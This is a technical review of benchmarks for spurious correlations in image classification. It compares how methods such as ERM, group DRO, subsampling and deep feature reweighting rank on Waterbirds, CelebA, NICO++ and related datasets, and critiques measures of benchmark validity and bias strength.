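Shifts in WILDS can also make each other worse. In the satellite images, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images came from later years. But Jeon and colleagues found little such effect when one of the shifts was a strong spurious correlation, perhaps because accuracy was already low.

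### Averaging over unlike shifts

Jeon and colleagues found that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with the others, which supports summarizing each method with a single average. But some of this consistency may arise because certain methods improve models generally. Augmentation, among the most successful remedies in their comparison, improved accuracy even without any shift.

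On SubpopBench, Group DRO averages 64.5% over the 12 datasets and ERM averages 59.9%. CheXpert alone accounts for 60% of that difference, and without it the lead shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.0. Group DRO did worse than ERM on five of the datasets, so someone whose data has a different kind of shift from CheXpert's could easily choose the wrong method by relying on the average.

The averaged numbers also differ in meaning. Random guessing would get about 50% on MetaShift, which has two classes, and 6% on Living17, which has 17. Living17 has no attribute labels, so its "worst group" is its worst class.

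Even an average over datasets with the same kind of shift can be misleading. On the three datasets that Ye and colleagues class as correlation shift, IRM averages 73.0% and ERM 63.1%. Nearly all of this lead comes from Colored MNIST, where IRM is 30 points ahead. IRM is about one point ahead on NICO and two points behind on CelebA.

The kind of shift also affects how well methods can estimate a model's accuracy on new images without labels. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), these methods failed on datasets where groups had a strong spurious correlation. They worked much better on groups without one, such as the separate object classes in a collection of photographs and drawings, where the average rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.79.

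Information about the shift can also help in choosing a training method. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, resampled existing datasets to produce many mixtures of spurious correlation, class imbalance and attribute imbalance. They recorded how well five methods did on each, then trained a program to predict the best method from a dataset's size and mixture of shifts. On new datasets, the program's choices led to a lower worst-group error than using any one of the five methods on all of them. However, the program mostly relied on attribute labels in the training data, so someone has to know which attribute to suspect.

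## What a score depends on besides the dataset

Worst-group accuracy also depends on how long the researchers trained the network, how they chose its settings and which network they started from. The table lists Waterbirds scores from three papers, all of which started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

| | ERM | Group DRO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sagawa and colleagues, default regularization** | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 |
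| **Same, strong weight penalty** | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 |
| **Same, early stopping** | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 |
| **Same, best of several settings** | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 |
| **Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, best of 50 settings** | 85.5% | 87.1% | 1.6 |
| **Roder and Schweighofer, stopped by plain validation accuracy** | 74.9% | 82.2% | 7.3 |

Depending on the row, group DRO is either hugely better than ERM or about the same.

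### When the training loss reaches zero

Regularization keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues either raised the penalty on large weights to 10,000 times its default or used early stopping, ending training after one pass through the images instead of 300.

With default regularization, the ERM and group DRO networks both classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Their loss was close to zero on every image. When every loss is zero, the average loss and the highest group average are both zero, so the same network is optimal for both methods. Group DRO can still give a group more weight, but it multiplies that weight by a gradient close to zero, so the network barely changes, even if it only memorized the minority images.

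The CelebA results fit this explanation, since both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, group DRO still scored 17 points higher. It may have led the network to a different solution before the losses fell to near zero, and some of the gap could be chance variation between runs.

With the strong penalty, neither network could fit every image, so the methods made different errors. ERM classified 97.6% of the training images correctly but only 35.7% of those in its worst group. Group DRO reached 97.5% even in its worst group, and it also had higher worst-group accuracy on the test images. But most of the increase in that test gap over default regularization came from ERM getting worse. Group DRO gained about 8 points, while ERM lost about 39. Comparing the methods under the same strong penalty therefore overstates group DRO's advantage.

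Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

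### Choosing a model with group labels

Model selection means choosing among trained models by their results on the validation images. If researchers select by worst-group accuracy, even a method that trains without group labels needs them for the validation images.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy for every method, including ERM. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and trained each combination five times. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues, who selected models the same way, got 63.7% and 47.8% with ERM from a smaller search that covered only three penalty strengths, with a fixed batch size and a preset learning rate for each. Wider tuning probably explains much of the improvement, though the two teams' code also differed.

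When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. With group labels available for selection, the best method beat ERM by only 7 points on the same average. Group labels therefore mattered more for choosing a model than for training it.

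The balanced validation set of Waterbirds also makes model selection without group labels easier than it would be in practice. Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. On these images, that metric already penalizes a model that relies on the background, as worst-class accuracy did in SubpopBench.

### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since any such rule depends on an assumption about the test data. DomainBed therefore compares nine methods, including ERM, under three of these rules on seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900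 networks in total.

| Images used to choose the settings | ERM | Best other method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-back images from the training domains** | 67.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| **Each training domain in turn, left out of training** | 63.8% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| **Images from the test domain** | 68.9% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no method beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point under any model-selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where the paper compared them. The paper suggests that ERM did better because of a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset of rotated digits, more training data. Some gains reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing a new method with a poorly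 tuned ERM.

The selection rule changed ERM's average by 5 points, more than the gap between the best and worst methods under any single rule. Much of this change came from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM's average ranged only from 68.7% to 70.7%.

ERM's strong results in DomainBed are compatible with group DRO's gains on Waterbirds. In DomainBed, group DRO treats each domain as a group, and in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the relationship between an image and its label probably depends little on the domain. Giving more weight to sketches, for example, doesn't break a link between background and label. ERM's results there are therefore evidence about changes of domain more than about shortcuts.

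### Balancing the data

Simple balancing gives most of the benefit of group DRO. In the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, all methods used group labels for model selection, but only the last three used them in training:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| **Just Train Twice** | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| **Reweighting by class** | 86.1% | 82.9% |
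| **Reweighting by group** | 87.6% | 84.3% |
| **Subsampling to equal groups** | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| **Group DRO** | 87.1% | 86.9% |

The differences between the last three methods are about as large as the variation between runs. Subsampling performed this well with only 224 training images on Waterbirds and about 5,500 on CelebA (3% of the original set). It was also the least affected when models were selected without group labels.

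Reweighting keeps the surplus majority images in the training set, and the weights stop mattering once the network fits every image and the loss reaches zero. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed this on an artificial problem, where reweighting worked only if they stopped training early enough. Subsampling avoids the problem by removing the correlation from the data, so the network never learns it, however long training lasts.

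However, balancing is not always enough. On one of the text datasets, group DRO beat every other method by more than 8 points. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the spurious cue in that dataset, a negation word, is useful for only a small share of the examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which retrains only this layer of an ERM network on balanced data. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, the method scored 90.7% on Waterbirds, well above ERM and group DRO.

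This works only if ERM has already learned to recognize the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on the usual composites and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Worst-group accuracy | Usual backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with no correlation** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **Trained with 95% matching backgrounds** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
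| **Trained with 100% matching backgrounds** | 38.4% | 94% |
| **Trained on grey backgrounds only** | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On images without backgrounds, the networks trained on correlated data recognized birds almost as well as those trained without the correlation. Their features were good, but the last layer gave too much weight to the features that represent the background. A low worst-group accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network failed to learn the core feature.

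Two networks can also get the same score for different reasons. The network in the last row of the table was trained on images without backgrounds, so it cannot have learned that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored about the same as ERM on the usual test images. Unfamiliar backgrounds seem to be enough to lower its accuracy.

The bird features might also come from ImageNet, which contains many birds, instead of from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a similar test without pretraining, on images with a digit in the top half as the spurious cue and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. Training a new last layer on balanced images still gave high accuracy if the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. The new layer also worked for vehicles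 when the digit contradicted the label in just 1% of the original training images.

Good features help little without balanced data to train the new layer. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training data, deep feature reweighting scored 15.1%, worse than group DRO's 27.6% and ERM's 33.4%.

### Larger pretrained models

New methods are still often tested on the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, as in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), but more recent image models can get very different scores. In *A²*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) tested DINOv2, a family of models that learn from photographs without labels. For the plain version, they kept the model fixed and trained a single layer on its features, without group labels. They also tested OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, without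 further training.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Spawrious, hard one-to-one | Spawrious, hard many-to-many | MetaShift cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest DINOv2** | 72.7% | 71.7% | 25.0% | 56.0% |
| **Largest DINOv2** | 92.8% | 77.7% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| **Largest DINOv2, deep feature reweighting** | 96.4% | 89.9% | 73.9% | 74.2% |
| **OpenCLIP, no further training** | 46.9% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 88.8% |

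Replacing the smallest DINOv2 model with the largest raised the Waterbirds score by 20 points without any mitigation method. The resulting score is higher than any of the group DRO scores at the start of this section. A method that gains 20 points on a ResNet-50 may therefore improve a newer model much less. The classifier in the third row scored 96.4%, but one that identified every bird correctly would score only about 93% on the uncorrected labels, so the classifier in the third row has probably learned some of the labeling errors.

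Spawrious remained difficult for the largest DINOv2 model, especially the many-to-many version. The better score on Waterbirds doesn't seem to come from focusing on the bird. Rammohan and colleagues measured how much of each model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the picture) fell inside a box around the bird. This share shrank as the DINOv2 models got larger. The larger models may instead represent birds in enough detail that the last layer can rely less on the background.

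OpenCLIP did worst on Waterbirds but best on two of the other three tasks. It was not trained on these datasets, so it cannot have learned their correlations from them. It may have learned to associate water with waterbirds from the web, but its low score may also be because "waterbird" is a vaguer label than "cat" or "corgi". Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6% on Waterbirds after Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background.

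Broad pretraining doesn't protect a model that then learns from strongly correlated data. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a CLIP model trained further on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% when the usual 95% of training birds matched their backgrounds, and 18.7% when all of them did. The older network of Kirichenko and colleagues scored 38.4% when all of them matched, although the training procedures differed.

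Even the scaling of a pretrained model's features can change the score. Whitening the features makes them uncorrelated, with equal variance. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), it raised the average accuracy over groups for two last-layer methods on Waterbirds but slightly lowered it for one of them on CelebA.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) describes Waterbirds and similar benchmarks as relatively close to the data that large models are trained on. Whether that data includes the source photographs is an open question, but they have been public for years, so a large web collection could easily contain some of them. A model trained on the original bird photographs could find the test birds easier to recognize, and this advantage would not extend to new photographs. The model would not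 learn the Waterbirds correlation from the originals, because the composites have different backgrounds. Searching the pretraining collections for near-copies of the test birds would help show whether the photographs were included.

### Little data and no group labels

The methods above mostly had hundreds of minority images for training or a balanced validation set. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) tests what happens without either. Delzer and Bender built small versions of four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group had 8 training and 2 validation images. A fifth dataset, of microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural correlation between follicle size and growth stage.

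Delzer and Bender first trained a small network from scratch with ERM, then tried to correct it with five methods. For most methods, they chose the settings using the average of the four groups' validation accuracies. With two validation images in a minority group, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points, so the choice depends heavily on luck.

Here are some of the results when the methods had the true group labels, as average accuracy over the four groups:

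| | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA hair colour, two small groups** | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| **Tissue slides, two small groups** | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| **Tissue slides, one small group** | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 75.4% |
| **Ovarian follicles** | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 83.9% |

The zero-loss problem also affected deep feature reweighting. On the four small datasets, the method had only 32 balanced images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly before the correction began. Delzer and Bender took these images from the training set to give every method the same data, and they acknowledge that held-out images would probably have worked better. On the follicles, the method had 372 images, and the network still misclassified some of them, which left errors for the method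 to correct.

Counterfactual distillation had the best average in six of the nine cases. It edits each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training set with its old label. The method needs no group labels, but the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, which provides a lot of extra information. Bender also helped develop the method, so a comparison by another team would be useful. On the follicles, its lead over deep feature reweighting was about one point, too small to mean much with around 150 test images.

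Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by making a heatmap for each image and clustering similar heatmaps. This worked almost perfectly for a simple cue, the brightness of the background behind a square. For hair colour, it gave no usable groups, and the images often clustered by background colour instead of gender. Automatic clustering rarely worked on any dataset, so they usually had to mark the clusters by hand, knowing what they were looking for.

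Four of the nine cases had to be left out because the estimated groups were too poor. In the rest, estimated labels usually led to lower accuracy than true labels. On the follicles, using estimated labels lowered the accuracy of deep feature reweighting from 82.7% to 76.1% and that of group DRO from 79.2% to 73.5%. In a few cases the estimated labels did better, which Delzer and Bender attribute mainly to the tiny validation groups.

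Scarce data may not be the only reason for the modest gains in this study. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also had only 56 images per group after subsampling Waterbirds, but they used a network pretrained on ImageNet and selected models on a much larger balanced validation set. Repeating the 2026 experiments with a pretrained network would show how much of the difficulty comes from having to learn features from 800 images.

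## Whether the benchmarks agree with one another

Developers who want a classifier to rely less on shortcuts will usually pick the mitigation method that did best on published benchmarks. A benchmark here is a dataset and the score used to rank methods on it, usually worst-group accuracy. Bell and colleagues found that benchmarks often produce quite different rankings, although two benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the methods in roughly the same order.

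### Waterbirds and NICO++

Across 19 methods in SubpopBench, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. These results come from runs in which every method had group labels. Deep feature reweighting was the best method on Waterbirds (91.0%) but the second worst on NICO++ (23.7%), where ERM scored 37.6%.

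The negative correlation is only about −0.15, and it depends on one method, deep feature reweighting. Without that method, the correlation is about +0.18. The rank correlation is about +0.16 even with the method included. With 19 methods, chance could easily produce any of these values. The scores show that the two benchmarks don't agree, but they don't show that methods which do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

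Deep feature reweighting does seem to perform poorly on NICO++, since its average accuracy there was also nine points below ERM's. The method relies on balanced validation images, and NICO++ has at most about 25 per group, so balancing the groups may leave too few images per class. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, the method balanced the classes instead and came first on both datasets.

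The rankings also changed between studies. When Bell and colleagues retrained the methods, focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies well, ranked first on NICO++. It had scored slightly below ERM in the earlier study. The top method on Waterbirds changed from deep feature reweighting to LISA. One likely reason is that the earlier study chose settings by accuracy on the test images, while the later one used validation images. A benchmark whose own ranking is this unstable cannot agree closely with any other benchmark.

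### Three requirements for a benchmark

Benchmarks that measure different things should rank methods differently, so disagreement alone doesn't make a benchmark bad. Bell and colleagues therefore set three requirements:

- **ERM failure:** An ERM network must do worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to mitigate. The measure is the standard deviation of the network's accuracy across groups.
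- **Discriminative power:** Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity:** A benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues measured the similarity between benchmarks using K, which is meant to capture how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. For each benchmark, they correlated its scores with those of every other benchmark and plotted the correlations against the differences in K. They fitted a straight line to the plot and reversed the sign of its slope. Waterbirds got 0.41, which means that its correlation with another benchmark falls by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K. A value near zero means that similarity in K makes little difference to agreement.

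### How K works

K compares two networks on the test images of the worst group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{RW})}{P(Y^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}}\mid X^{\text{WG}}_{\text{test}},M_{ERM})}$$

X and Y are the images and their correct labels. M_ERM is a network trained with ERM, and M_RW is the same network trained with reweighting by group. Each probability measures how strongly a network favours the correct labels.

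Suppose the ERM network typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 in the worst group, and the reweighted network gives it 0.75. The ratio is 3.75, and its natural logarithm, K, is 1.32, which is the value for Waterbirds. (The published values are probably averages per image, because a total of 1.32 over hundreds of images would be negligible.) A high K means reweighting helps the worst group a lot, which Bell and colleagues take as a sign that the correlation makes the task hard. A K of zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it does harm.

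A simpler measure would be the strength of the correlation between attribute and label, but it does not show whether a network can use the attribute. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with noise would remove the shortcut but leave the recorded correlation unchanged. As it should, K fell when Bell and colleagues added noise to the background and rose when they added noise to the bird, which makes the background more useful by comparison. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets.

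These are the results for the image datasets:

| | K | Spread of ERM accuracy across groups, in points | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 2.39 | 23.6 | Deep feature reweighting | 87.8% |
| **CheXpert** | 1.35 | 31.5 | Class-balanced loss | 75.1% |
| **Waterbirds** | 1.32 | 12.7 | LISA | 87.0% |
| **Citybirds** | 1.32 | 15.6 | Reweighting | 90.5% |
| **Coloured digits** | 0.80 | 35.7 | LISA | 71.1% |
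| **Animals and plants** | 0.22 | 6.5 | Group DRO | 91.8% |
| **MetaShift** | 0.18 | 9.8 | Resampling | 80.0% |
| **ImageNet backgrounds** | −0.01 | 0.7 | Classifier retraining | 78.2% |
| **NICO++** | −0.47 | 11.1 | Focal loss | 37.8% |

The nine datasets have eight different winners, though some won narrowly. The coloured digits have the largest spread across groups but only a moderate K. Label noise may be part of the reason, since no network can give a high probability to randomly flipped labels.

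A high K can come from class imbalance without any shortcut. CheXpert, the set of chest X-rays, has a K of 1.35, slightly above that of Waterbirds, but its attributes have almost no correlation with the label. Yang and colleagues give it a Cramér's V of 0.03, compared with 0.87 for Waterbirds. CheXpert's classes are severely imbalanced, and weighting images by group size also corrects much of that imbalance. Comparing the group-weighted network with a class-weighted one instead of an ERM network would better separate the effect of class imbalance from that of a shortcut.

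### Testing the test with two new datasets

Bell and colleagues made two datasets to check their approach. One of them, Citybirds, replaces the water and land backgrounds of Waterbirds with streets and downtown areas, and with farms and cultivated fields. They used the Waterbirds script and kept the group sizes the same. Since only the backgrounds changed, Citybirds and Waterbirds should give similar results, and both have a K of 1.32 and a convergent validity of 0.41.

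This shows that the measures are stable when the backgrounds change, but Citybirds is not an independent test of Waterbirds. The two datasets share the same birds, cut-outs and group sizes, and Citybirds probably also inherits the mislabelled species. Even so, LISA, the best method on Waterbirds, scored 88.5% on Citybirds, behind group DRO at 89.5% and reweighting at 90.5%.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 language models across 56 benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. A stronger check on Waterbirds would therefore use a dataset with a different design, such as unedited bird photographs selected to match its group sizes.

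The other new dataset is the control set of animals and plants, in which region (Asia or Europe) offers no usable shortcut. Its group sizes match those of Waterbirds, so region is as strongly correlated with class as background is with bird type in Waterbirds. Despite this correlation, its K was low and its convergent validity was −0.01, as they should be when there is no usable shortcut. ERM's accuracy still varied between groups, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so unequal accuracy alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

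### Why ImageNet backgrounds fails

The ImageNet backgrounds benchmark, based on nine-class photographs from Xiao and colleagues, failed all three requirements. ERM did about equally well on every group, the methods' scores had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, and the benchmark's convergent validity was 0.03.

SubpopBench's setup partly explains this. The benchmark has no background labels for these images, so it treats each class as a group. The classes are the same size, so reweighting gives every image equal weight and is identical to ERM. Yang and colleagues report exactly the same scores for the two methods. K therefore has to be close to zero, whether or not the backgrounds mislead the network. This is a good reason not to rank group-based methods on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that networks ignore the backgrounds.

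The two teams' results also differ in their spread across groups. For ERM, Yang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.4% and a worst-class accuracy of 81.0%. With nine equal classes, that implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points, compared with the other team's 0.7. The teams must have used different groups or different test images.

The cut-offs for counting a benchmark as valid are also unclear. Bell and colleagues count MetaShift as valid, although its scores had a standard deviation of 2.95 points across methods, not much more than the 2.2 points for ImageNet backgrounds. Its convergent validity is 0.15, well below the 0.33 to 0.41 of CelebA, CheXpert, Waterbirds and Citybirds.

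### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on it. The usual alternative is to pick the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks favoured resampling, which draws equally from every group.

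They tried the three approaches on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the developer's own. One was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task has 42 kinds of object, and the groups are geographic regions.

| Worst-group accuracy | Closest benchmark | Group DRO | Resampling | Best method on the closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | CheXpert | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% |
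| **CheXpert** | Citybirds | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% |
| **Citybirds** | Waterbirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% |
| **Coloured digits** | Waterbirds | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% |
| **MetaShift** | Coloured digits | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% |
| **NICO++** | MetaShift | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% |
| **Waterbirds** | Citybirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% |
| **Dollar Street** | NICO++ | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% |
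| **Average** | | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

By the paper's count, the closest benchmark led to the best result in five of eight cases. One of these, NICO++, is a tie because the rule chose resampling there too. The rule did better than group DRO alone in six cases. Eight coin tosses would give six or more heads about 14% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the rule works.

The gains are also small. On average, the rule scored about 0.3 points higher than always using group DRO and 0.5 points lower than always using resampling, which doesn't require calculating K. The rule's advantage over group DRO was 0.26 points on the coloured digits and 0.19 on CelebA. For comparison, Yang and colleagues found standard deviations of about one point across runs of both group DRO and resampling on Waterbirds.

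Without MetaShift, the rule would have the best average of the three, ahead of resampling. The MetaShift scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 test images. If that is the group's size, the 7.7-point gap between resampling and the rule's choice amounts to five images. The rule's choice was also close, since MetaShift differs in K by 0.62 from the coloured digits and by 0.65 from NICO++.

The NICO++ scores look even less reliable. Three runs average 33.33% if they all score 33.33%, 35.56% if one scores 40% instead, and 37.78% if two do. Simple fractions like 1/3 and 2/5 suggest that the worst groups contain only a few images. Focal loss may have beaten resampling on NICO++ because a single run scored differently.

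This matters for Dollar Street, where the rule chose focal loss because of its win on NICO++. Focal loss reached a worst-group accuracy of 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for group DRO, a gain of 0.6 points that could easily be luck. Dollar Street also has a low K, and Bell and colleagues say that other factors may explain its difficulty. Earlier work found that vision models do worse on images from outside the West, and Bell and colleagues ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are useful for reducing this Western bias. A stove may look different from one region to another, and reducing reliance on a shortcut would not help a network recognize an unfamiliar stove.

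### Limits of K and of agreement

The evidence for convergent validity comes from very few benchmarks. Each fitted line has fewer than a dozen points, and some datasets have no close neighbour. The benchmark closest to CelebA is more than one unit of K away. The test of the rule excludes one of the text datasets because K depends on the type of network and cannot be compared between text and image models.

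The comparison is also somewhat circular, because K measures how much reweighting helps and many of the methods compared are forms of reweighting or resampling. These methods will tend to help more on datasets with a higher K, so benchmarks with similar values of K may agree partly because of how K is defined. A better test would group the benchmarks using one set of methods and check their agreement using methods that work differently.

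K can also change with the starting network. Yang and colleagues tried deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds with several pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of network than the ResNet-50. Its advantage over ERM was about 38 points with a transformer trained on captioned web images and about 5 points with one trained on billions of Instagram photographs. K is based on reweighting rather than deep feature reweighting, but it could easily vary as much, and a developer with a newer network might find a different benchmark closest.

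Calculating K requires group labels, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* says manual labelling is often infeasible. A developer who has the labels could instead train a few candidate methods and compare them on their own validation images. This takes more computation than calculating K, but it directly measures how well each method works on the developer's data. Neither approach is reliable when there are only a few minority images.

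How well a dataset separates methods can depend on its size. In a version of the coloured digits in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), IRM beat ERM by three points with 500 training images but by only one point with 2,000. The paper also suggests that the coloured digits, CelebA and Waterbirds all favour methods that use group information because each has a fairly simple spurious cue whose link to the label changes strongly. Subtler changes, such as those in DomainBed, may not suit these methods. If so, the three datasets could agree with one another and still be a poor guide to subtler shifts.

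Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks with each other because no ground truth is available, but this cannot reveal a flaw they share. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data have such a flaw. ERM often does best on them, and the paper attributes this to the test data, which lack the changes in spurious correlations that would lower a model's accuracy. These benchmarks could rank methods in the same order without measuring resistance to shortcuts. Datasets with built-in shortcuts do contain such changes, but they could agree with one another because their makers chose similar correlation strengths and equally obvious cues.

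## How strong and how common the built-in correlations are

The correlations in built datasets may also differ from those in ordinary data. Kuang and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) argue that real correlations are usually weaker and are informative in only some of the images. They propose a separate measure for each property.

### Measuring strength and coverage

Bias magnitude is how far one value of the spurious attribute shifts the distribution of labels:

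$$\rho_a=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

P(y) is the share of training images that have label y, and P(y|a) is the share among training images with attribute value a. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these two distributions. It is zero if images with that attribute value have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

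Bias prevalence is the share of images whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

$$\text{prevalence}=\sum_{a:\,\rho_a>\theta}P(a)$$

Simpler measures can mislead. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but this figure overstates the link between gender and hair color because 85% of all the people are not blond. An earlier measure uses entropy, which captures how unpredictable the label is, but it can miss a correlation. If 90% of all images in a dataset of cows and camels show cows, but 90% of those with grass show camels, the entropy is the same for both distributions, while the KL divergence between them is 1.76 nats.

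Both new measures use only counts from the training data, whereas the correlation shift of Ye and colleagues takes the test data into account. Unlike Bell and colleagues' K, the new measures do not show whether a network can use the attribute.

### Waterbirds and CelebA compared

Waterbirds make up 23.2% of the training images in Waterbirds but 85.2% of those with a water background. The magnitude for water is therefore

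$$0.232\,\ln\frac{0.232}{0.852}+0.768\,\ln\frac{0.768}{0.148}\approx-0.30+1.26=0.96$$

The same calculation for the other attribute values gives:

| | Share of training images | Label share overall | Label share with this value | Bias magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds, water** | 26% | 23% waterbirds | 85% waterbirds | 0.96 |
| **Waterbirds, land** | 74% | 23% waterbirds | 2% waterbirds | 0.43 |
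| **CelebA, male** | 42% | 15% blond | 2% blond | 0.18 |
| **CelebA, female** | 58% | 15% blond | 24% blond | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.1, which Kuang and colleagues use for their main comparison, Waterbirds has a prevalence of 1 and CelebA a prevalence of 0.42. Every background in Waterbirds is strongly correlated with the type of bird, so every image either follows the shortcut or contradicts it. In CelebA, knowing that a person is a woman changes the odds of blond hair only a little, so Kuang and colleagues call images of women bias-neutral.

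The prevalence for CelebA depends heavily on the threshold, dropping to 0 at 0.2 and rising to 1 at 0.02. It also depends on the order of the two distributions in the formula, since the KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping them lowers the magnitude for men to 0.098, just under the original threshold, which lowers the prevalence to 0. The prevalence for Waterbirds stays at 1 after the swap, so the contrast between the two datasets is more reliable than the exact number for CelebA.

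### The evidence from COCO and COMPAS

The main comparison uses two real datasets, COCO and COMPAS. In COCO, gender is correlated with skateboards. COMPAS contains a commercial program's estimates of how likely convicted people are to reoffend, and these estimates are correlated with race. At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.08 for COCO and 0.15 for COMPAS, compared with 1 for existing benchmarks.

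Two datasets are a small basis for a claim about the real world, and COMPAS contains tabular data about people, not images. The paper's appendix adds two more tabular datasets, on income and credit, in which the correlation again looks unlike those in the usual benchmarks. But it also plots heavy makeup against gender in CelebA, where Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation takes the same form as in the constructed datasets, with each gender paired with its own label.

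The makeup correlation is close to total. CelebA's test set has 7,715 men, and *Bias Mimicking* (2022) found that only 9 are labeled "heavy makeup". For 4 of these 9, its authors could not tell by looking whether the label was right.

Prevalence also depends on which attribute is the label, even when the photographs and the correlation are the same. According to *SwordBench*, 7.3% of CelebA's training images show a necktie, and 99.76% of the people wearing one are men. If the task is to predict gender and the necktie is the cue, wearing a tie has a magnitude of about 2.8 and not wearing one has a magnitude near zero, so the prevalence is 0.07, much like COCO's. If the task is to detect neckties and gender is the cue, being a woman has a magnitude of 0.33 because women in CelebA almost never wear ties, which raises the prevalence to 0.58.

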